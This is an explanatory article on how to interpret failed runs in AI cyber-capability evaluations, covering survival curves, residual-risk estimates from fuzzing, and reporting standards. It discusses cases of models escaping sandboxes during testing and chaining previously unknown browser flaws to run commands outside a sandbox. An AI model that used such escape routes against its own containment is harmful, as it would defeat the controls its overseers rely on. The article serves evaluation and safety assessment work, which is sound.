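Most failed runs end because the agent runs out of time, tokens or money. The evaluators then know only that the agent had not succeeded by the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they solve it with survival curves, which use each patient's data up to the point when observation stopped.

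The same method gives a time-to-compromise curve, which estimates the share of attacks that will have succeeded by each hour. Suppose an agent makes ten runs. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours. A server failure interrupts two others at 10 hours, and the remaining five reach the limit of 40 hours. At each success, the evaluators look only at the runs that were still going:

| Hour of success | Runs still going | Estimated share of attacks that have not yet succeeded |
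|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 15 | 7 | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 30 | 6 | 77% × 5/6 = 64% |

The estimated chance of success within 40 hours is therefore 36%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 37.5%. The curve also shows that the three successes' average time of 17 hours is misleading, because more than half of all attacks would probably take longer than 40 hours or never succeed.

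The method assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone about as well as the others. If evaluators stop runs because the agent looks stuck, the remaining runs are the more promising ones, and the curve rises too fast. They should either let those runs continue or report their stopping rule.

With a null result, the curve stays at zero up to the limit and doesn't show what happens afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. If AISI had stopped all 12 runs after five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures and an upper bound of 22% on the success rate, although the model eventually succeeded in every run. That bound would have been correct for a five-hour attack, but far too low if the attacker had two days.

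If an agent fails ten 24-hour runs, the upper bound on its chance of success is 26% for a 24-hour attack. Extrapolating to a 72-hour attack raises the bound to 59%, assuming the chance of success is the same in every hour. But in a long attack, success is nearly impossible at first and becomes more likely as the agent completes the early steps, so even 59% may be too low.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

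Software testers face a similar question when they search for bugs and find none. One way they search is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) study the risk that remains after a fuzzing campaign finds no bugs, which they define in terms of the chance that further testing would find one.

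The approach comes from ecology. An ecologist who has counted animals in a forest can estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. If the ecologist has seen many species exactly once, there are probably others still unseen. For a program, the "species" can be branches, the alternative routes through its code. If *f*₁ branches have been reached exactly once after *n* inputs, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about *f*₁/*n*.

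Suppose a campaign of ten million inputs has reached 20 branches exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input reaches something new is two in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would still reach something new about every eight minutes, so it is too early to stop. A first bug would also be something new, so the estimate is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one.

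Evaluators could do something similar with an agent's logs. Suppose three internal services on a network each appear in only one of ten failed runs. The next run would reach about 0.3 new services on average, which suggests that the agent has not yet found everything it can reach. If every run reached the same few machines, more runs by the same agent would probably add little.

The comparison with fuzzing has limits. A fuzzing campaign can have billions of inputs, while an evaluation may have a dozen runs, so the evaluation's estimate is very rough. The agent also can't see most of the network. If every run gets stuck at the web server, the logs show nothing new because the agent never saw the machines behind it.

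The estimate also depends on the tester. The simple formula assumes that the fuzzer chooses all its inputs in the same way, but greybox fuzzers change what they try as they learn from earlier inputs. Böhme and colleagues show that this biases the estimate. Separate runs of one agent avoid part of this problem if each starts afresh. But a new model may attack in an entirely different way, so the estimate only describes the risk from continuing with the same agent. A company also has to worry about attackers who use a better one.

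### Mythos Preview's failures

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a null result on a hardened target. Outside testers had an early version of the model try to escape from sandboxes. According to Anthropic, the model was very good at escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration errors, but in a harder test it "failed to find any novel exploits in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches".

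The successful escapes serve as a rough positive control because they make it unlikely that the model refused or did not know how to attack a sandbox. They would be a better control if Anthropic had said that the testers used the same sandbox with one weakness restored. The model may still have failed because the sandbox had no way out, the way out was too hard to find, or the budget was too small. Anthropic does not give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the success rate. It does not give the budget for this test either, but it describes the outside results as a lower limit and says that performance was still improving at the token limit.

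Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so a general inability to find new flaws cannot explain the failure. The oldest flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence about one sandbox under undisclosed conditions than about the limits of the model.

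Later models have escaped from some comparable targets. Anthropic's own Mythos 5 offers little guidance, because Anthropic says only that it scores modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests such as exploit development. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is more informative. It has 22 challenges based on three kinds of software: runtimes, which execute programs; parsers, which read files; and egress proxies, which control outgoing traffic. The agent receives the source code and must recover a flag. OpenAI reports these results:

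| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| File parsers | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Egress proxies | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On the parsers and proxies, Sol had 17 failures and no successes. Astra then solved six of those 17, so at least six of the targets Sol failed on were solvable. The comparison with Mythos Preview's sandbox is looser, because OpenAI says that in its own systems, further layers such as containers and virtual machines surround this kind of software, so breaking one layer would not be a complete escape. Astra's results don't show that the sandbox in the earlier test could be escaped, but they are a reason not to treat Mythos Preview's failure as evidence that the sandbox was secure.

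Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, should also be interpreted narrowly. AISI notes that the model got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computing, so the result does not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An agent that fails at step 2 of 7 hasn't attempted the other five. Anthropic treated the failure as a limit on how much the model had improved. Within weeks, a newer version of the model completed the range.

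### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

Failures and successes carry different weight when a company has to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them.
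- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a complete, new kind of attack on hardened targets.

In August 2026, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. On 1 September it concluded, based partly on tests by its own experts, that Astra met the definition.

In those tests, Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. It had source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. In the browser, Astra combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands outside the sandbox. On the operating system, it took Astra less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

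The browser test also shows why evaluators must verify a success. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the security measures in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. With a 40-hour limit, the experts would have recorded a failure on the public version despite the earlier success on the weaker build.

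Once the experts had confirmed the attack on the official release, failures elsewhere could not show that Astra was unable to break into a hardened browser. But one such success does not meet the first condition of the Critical definition, which calls for exploits of all severity levels in "many" systems. Two targets are not many, and OpenAI does not report how often Astra would succeed on either. OpenAI's conclusion therefore also depends on other tests and on how it interprets the definition. The second condition sets no minimum number of systems, but evaluators still have to judge whether an attack is new.

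OpenAI's results are compatible with Irregular's finding that Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, because the targets and conditions differed. For example, Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's did. The sample was also small. Astra failed all seven of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges, but if those are a fair sample of similar targets, its true success rate on such targets could still be as high as 35%.

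To rule out a capability, evaluators would have to show that the agent fails under every condition an attacker might create. OpenAI says its results are a lower limit because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal more capability. A failed attempt therefore supports only a limited claim, such as that this version of the model, with these tools and this budget, did not break into these targets.

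Another reason to treat an agent's failures cautiously is that one wrong decision may be much worse than the other. Suppose a company believes that releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards would be 20 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. It should delay whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Suppose it initially puts that probability at 50% and tests the model on a target with a known path. Nine independent failures are enough to justify the release if a dangerous model would succeed in 30% of runs, but the company needs 59 if a dangerous model would succeed in only 5%.

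Nobody can test all conditions, so one objection to this standard is that it could block every release. In practice, companies do accept failures as evidence. OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the level below Critical, based on its tests. Such a judgment is easier to defend if the model fails at something much easier than the attack in question. An agent that can't exploit a published flaw on an undefended network, despite good tools and a large budget, is very unlikely to take over a hardened one. In 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which set out why a system lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. These arguments become harder to make as models pass the easier tests, because failures on the difficult targets that remain are weaker evidence.

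### What a report of a null result should disclose

Readers can judge a null only if they can work through the rival explanations themselves. For that, they need the following information:

- The target: its software versions and patches, its defences, any faults in the setup, and what the builders know about possible paths. Evaluators may have to withhold details that would help attackers.
- The agent: the exact version of the model, its tools and instructions, its starting position, and which safeguards were active.
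- The runs: how many there were, how many the evaluators excluded and why, and how many were on the same network.
- The endings: how many runs reached the budget limit, how many ended in a refusal, how many the agent gave up, and how far each one got.
- The controls: how often the agent succeeded with a known weakness restored, and how hard that weakness was to find and exploit.
- The calculation: the upper bound on the success rate, with a warning if the runs probably failed together.

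Evaluators should also date the result and update it if a later agent gets in. A short report on the patched three-machine network might read: "In March, the agent failed all ten runs on the patched network, with a budget of ten million tokens per run. Seven runs reached the token limit, and three ended when the agent gave up. None got past the web server. With the old web server software restored, the agent succeeded in eight of ten runs. The failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% at this budget, and the rate could be higher with a larger one. Nobody has shown that the patched network has no attack path."
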